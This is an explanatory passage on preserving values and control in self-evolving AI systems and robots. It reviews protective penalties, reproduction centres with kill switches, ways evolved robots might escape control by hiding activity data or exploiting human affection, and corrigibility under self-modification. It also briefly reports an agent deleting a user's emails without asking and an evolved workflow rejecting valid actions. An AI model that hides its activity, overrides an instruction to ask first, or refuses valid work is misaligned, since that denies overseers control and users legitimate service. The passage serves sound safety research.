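L(R) + λΩ(R, R_old)

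where L is the error on the new tasks, Ω measures how far R departs from what supported the old abilities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a model's weights θ, the penalty is

Ω = ½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,old)²

where Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on weight i.

For example, suppose two weights both start at 0, and the error on a new task is ½(θ₁ − 1)² + ½(θ₂ − 1)², which is lowest when both weights are 1. Let F be 10 for the first weight and 0.1 for the second, and let λ be 1. The best compromise moves the first weight to 0.09 and the second to 0.91. The estimated damage to the old tasks is 0.08, compared with 5.05 if both weights had moved to 1. With this protection, the error on the new task falls from 1 to 0.42, whereas without it the error could fall to 0.

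Yu and colleagues used a different form of the penalty for each part of an agent. For workflows, they told the rewriting program to follow the original workflow's goals, output rules and ways of avoiding failure. They merged similar stored skills and protected useful ones from deletion. They also protected memories with a reliable record. The results below come from systems that had since learned other tasks.

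| What evolves | Measure | Ordinary evolution | CPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow, rewritten by GPT-5.1 | Simple customer-service tasks | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| Skills, with GPT-4o mini | Algebra problems | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Model, Qwen3-0.6B | Anatomy questions | 29.4% | 30.5% |
| Memory | Average retention gap (lower is better) | 2.3% | 0.7% |

CPE also raised the workflow's score on the complex tasks it was adapting to, from 23.9% to 33.4%. Ordinary evolution had kept adding checks until the workflow sometimes rejected valid actions or gave up on tasks it could have completed. Preservation therefore involved no trade-off in this case. But the percentages on simple tasks are consistent with test sets of 14, 30 and 24 tasks, so the gain on those tasks would be eight more successes out of 68. The gains for skills and models were much smaller, between 0.1 and 2.6 percentage points.

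These are all abilities, and Yu and colleagues explicitly leave the loss of safety aside. In principle, their method could treat refusing harmful requests as one more old task. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) does something close to this. It identifies the part of a language model that causes refusals and penalises KL divergence there, measured on 64 reference samples. Safety collapsed as the unconstrained models improved, but with the penalty it stayed above 95% and the models improved just as much. Using a separate safety model to score outputs, instead of the penalty, slowed both the loss of safety and the gain in ability.

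This is encouraging evidence that such penalties can protect a value-like behaviour. Designers still need examples of the behaviour and a model that already has it. If the model refuses requests because they contain dangerous words, the penalty will preserve that habit, even if the designers intended something else. The penalty is also a term in a weighted sum, so it has the weakness shown in the cat example. If the new task in the two-weight example counted ten times as much, the protected weight would move to 0.5 instead of 0.09.

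### Control over copying

The measures so far affect what a child is like, but people can also decide whether it is created. In *Robot Evolution*, Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021) consider physical robots whose bodies and controllers both evolve. A factory would build each robot from its genotype, using 3D-printed parts and ready-made components such as batteries.

One proposal is to let robots reproduce only in one or a few reproduction centres. Staff could inspect a genotype before building the robot, test the newborn robot before releasing it, and limit daily production. A "kill switch" could stop all reproduction. A production limit also limits the population, whatever the robots' goals or behaviour, provided that they can't reproduce elsewhere. If a single centre builds at most ten robots a day and each lasts at most 200 days, there can never be more than 2,000.

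The centre protects the intended value by giving people repeated chances to intervene, but it doesn't build any value into the robots. Eiben and colleagues also consider giving the robots values, such as having no wish to reproduce independently. They warn that evolution could change these values, so the centre would have to check that each newborn robot still has them. The technology to keep values fixed while the robots change doesn't exist yet.

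They also discuss how robots might escape control. They think robots are very unlikely to reproduce outside the centre, and people could make it harder by controlling the supply of an essential ingredient. They think it more realistic that robots would stop sharing data about their activities, which a compulsory recorder, like an aircraft's black box, could partly prevent. Out of affection, people might also give robots with big eyes or appealing sounds extra energy, let them reproduce or leave the switch alone, and selection would then favour those features. People might even come to see the robots as a form of life and object to the switch on moral grounds.

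A program needs no factory, so a centre for software would have to control access to computing power and to the program's files. Stopping a program can also be difficult. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that began deleting a user's emails after a routine for shortening its working memory had discarded an instruction to ask first. The user couldn't stop it remotely, and even a working off switch wouldn't have restored the emails already deleted. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) notes that restoring an earlier version undoes only the effects that the recovery system covers, so it recommends authorisation and spending limits for actions with serious consequences.

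### A lasting drive

The email agent lost its rule because the rule was only a passage of text in its memory. A motive built into the agent might last longer. In *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) proposes a small adaptive component that would determine whether an agent continues, stops or changes what it is doing, while a language model works out how to do it. This drive would persist from one task to the next. Shkolnikov calls the component the "id" and the language model the "ego", terms borrowed from psychoanalysis.

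The experiment tests only the first part, in a simulated dish with a moving food source. A controller steers a body for a limited time, which runs out 20 times more slowly near food. In the worlds that require sensing, the controller has only 20 parameters. When its time runs out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller takes over the same body. Controllers that stay near food last longer and leave more copies, although none receives a reward or an instruction to find it.

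In the first world, built-in guidance already brought the body close to the food, and the controllers evolved a constant backward push that held it just inside the right area without using the sensors. Shkolnikov then made the guidance out of date, so that a constant push no longer worked, and the controllers evolved to steer by the food sensor. They spent 68% to 86% of the time near food, compared with at most 41% for any constant push.

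In the third world, the sensor's left and right were swapped halfway through. Controllers that could no longer evolve kept their old rule and steered away from the food, spending less than 1% of their time near it. Populations that continued to evolve reversed the rule and recovered in all three runs.

The frozen controllers kept their rule exactly, but it stopped leading them to food, so the evolving controllers kept eating only by abandoning it. The link between food and survival stayed fixed throughout because Shkolnikov had built it into the world. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that a drive can preserve a value the environment doesn't reward, and Shkolnikov doesn't claim that it can. He places permissions and hard constraints outside the drive, and says that continued adaptation could erode alignment if breaking a constraint helped the system persist. The experiment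 didn't test that risk or the combination with a language model.

### Control and creativity

All these measures are easier to apply when designers know what they are looking for. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses open-ended searches such as Tierra, which keep producing new kinds of solutions instead of working towards one specified goal. The paper distinguishes the designers' ideal objective, the explicit incentives in the algorithm and the incentives of the agents it produces. These correspond respectively to the intended value, the fitness function and the held objective.

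In an ordinary search, designers try to make the explicit incentives match the ideal objective. In an open-ended search, they choose incentives that they hope will lead to the objective indirectly, much as biological evolution rewarded survival and reproduction and eventually produced human intelligence, so holding the incentives fixed guarantees very little about the agents. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, and they don't know how far such control can work. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can shape what evolution has produced. But when people released cane toads in Australia to solve a problem, the toads damaged the ecosystem and didn't solve it.

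One drawback of control is that the search must avoid dangerous candidates without trying them. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* lists unsafe exploration among five kinds of accident drawn from earlier work on machine learning, along with side effects, reward hacking, the expense of human oversight and unfamiliar situations. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest a benchmark in which a search must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever running one that crashes into a wall.

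Suppose a filter predicts which candidates will crash and blocks them. Out of 1,000 candidates, 100 would crash. The filter blocks 99 of those and misses one, but it also blocks 270 of the 900 harmless candidates, or 30%. It probably blocks the most original harmless designs at the highest rate, because they least resemble the examples used to train it.

Sheth and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two makes the third worse. Their suggestion to keep the search close to behaviours already known to be safe shows how this can happen. If a robot may try only speeds within 1 centimetre per second of a speed that people have approved, and each approval takes a day, the top speed can rise by at most 1 centimetre per second a day. The team can speed up this progress by approving speeds without proper tests or by allowing larger jumps,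 but both reduce safety. They also suggest limiting how much each version may differ from the last. Under a limit of 20 lines of code, a redesign that needs 200 changed lines would take at least ten versions, and would be impossible if the versions in between didn't work.

The trade-off seems avoidable in at least some evolutionary search. Safe mutations broke fewer networks and led to solutions faster, and the refusal penalty caused no measured loss of ability. In both cases, however, the researchers knew which behaviour to protect and had examples of it. Open-ended search keeps producing things that earlier examples don't cover, so a safety test that works for one generation may not work for a much later one. Sheth and colleagues therefore want testing and oversight to continue for as long as the system changes.

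That oversight also has a drawback, since people have to stay involved. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an agent can preserve a safety property across many rounds of modification without human input to its goals, feedback, updates or actions.

Designers have good reasons to accept some of the risk. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues that AI can't become superhuman without open-endedness, although it also warns of misgeneralised goals and suggests borrowing methods of safe exploration. Open-ended search can also help with safety by generating unusual situations that reveal a system's failures. A team could evolve difficult test rooms for the cleaning robot and find the wall-followers before selling any robots.

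### Fixing the wrong value

All the measures above assume that the value deserves protection. Ecoffet and colleagues question this, arguing from human history that nearly everything of moral worth, including justice, creativity and love, came from people going beyond what evolution selected for. A species that held its original objective perfectly fixed would have had none of it. They contrast this with a thought experiment about a very capable system that must make as many paperclips as possible, and that might understand its goal is trivial yet still use up the planet's resources to pursue it.

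The human example shows that departing from the selecting objective can be good, but people judge the result by the values they ended up with. An AI system that went beyond its designers' incentives could end up with values that nobody else shares. Ecoffet and colleagues mention moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, as a reason capable agents might reach the same moral conclusions as people. But philosophers dispute moral realism, and even if it is true, an agent could recognise a moral truth without caring about it.

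Letting people revise the value is safer than letting it drift. The team could fix a few narrow rules it is sure of, such as the rule about cats, and keep the broader aims open to correction. For this to work, the robot must remain able to learn from corrections, and self-modification can destroy that ability. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that if an agent can enlarge its own capacity without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer generalise to new situations.

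Suppose the robot has ten yes-or-no sensors, which can combine in 1,024 ways, and its rule for slowing down depends on only two of those sensors. The rule then has four cases, and 100 varied corrections would almost certainly cover them all. If the robot rewrites itself to store a separate response for every combination, the same corrections would fix at most 100 responses and leave at least 924 unchanged. To keep the value correctable, the team would have to forbid that rewrite, even if it made the robot better at cleaning.
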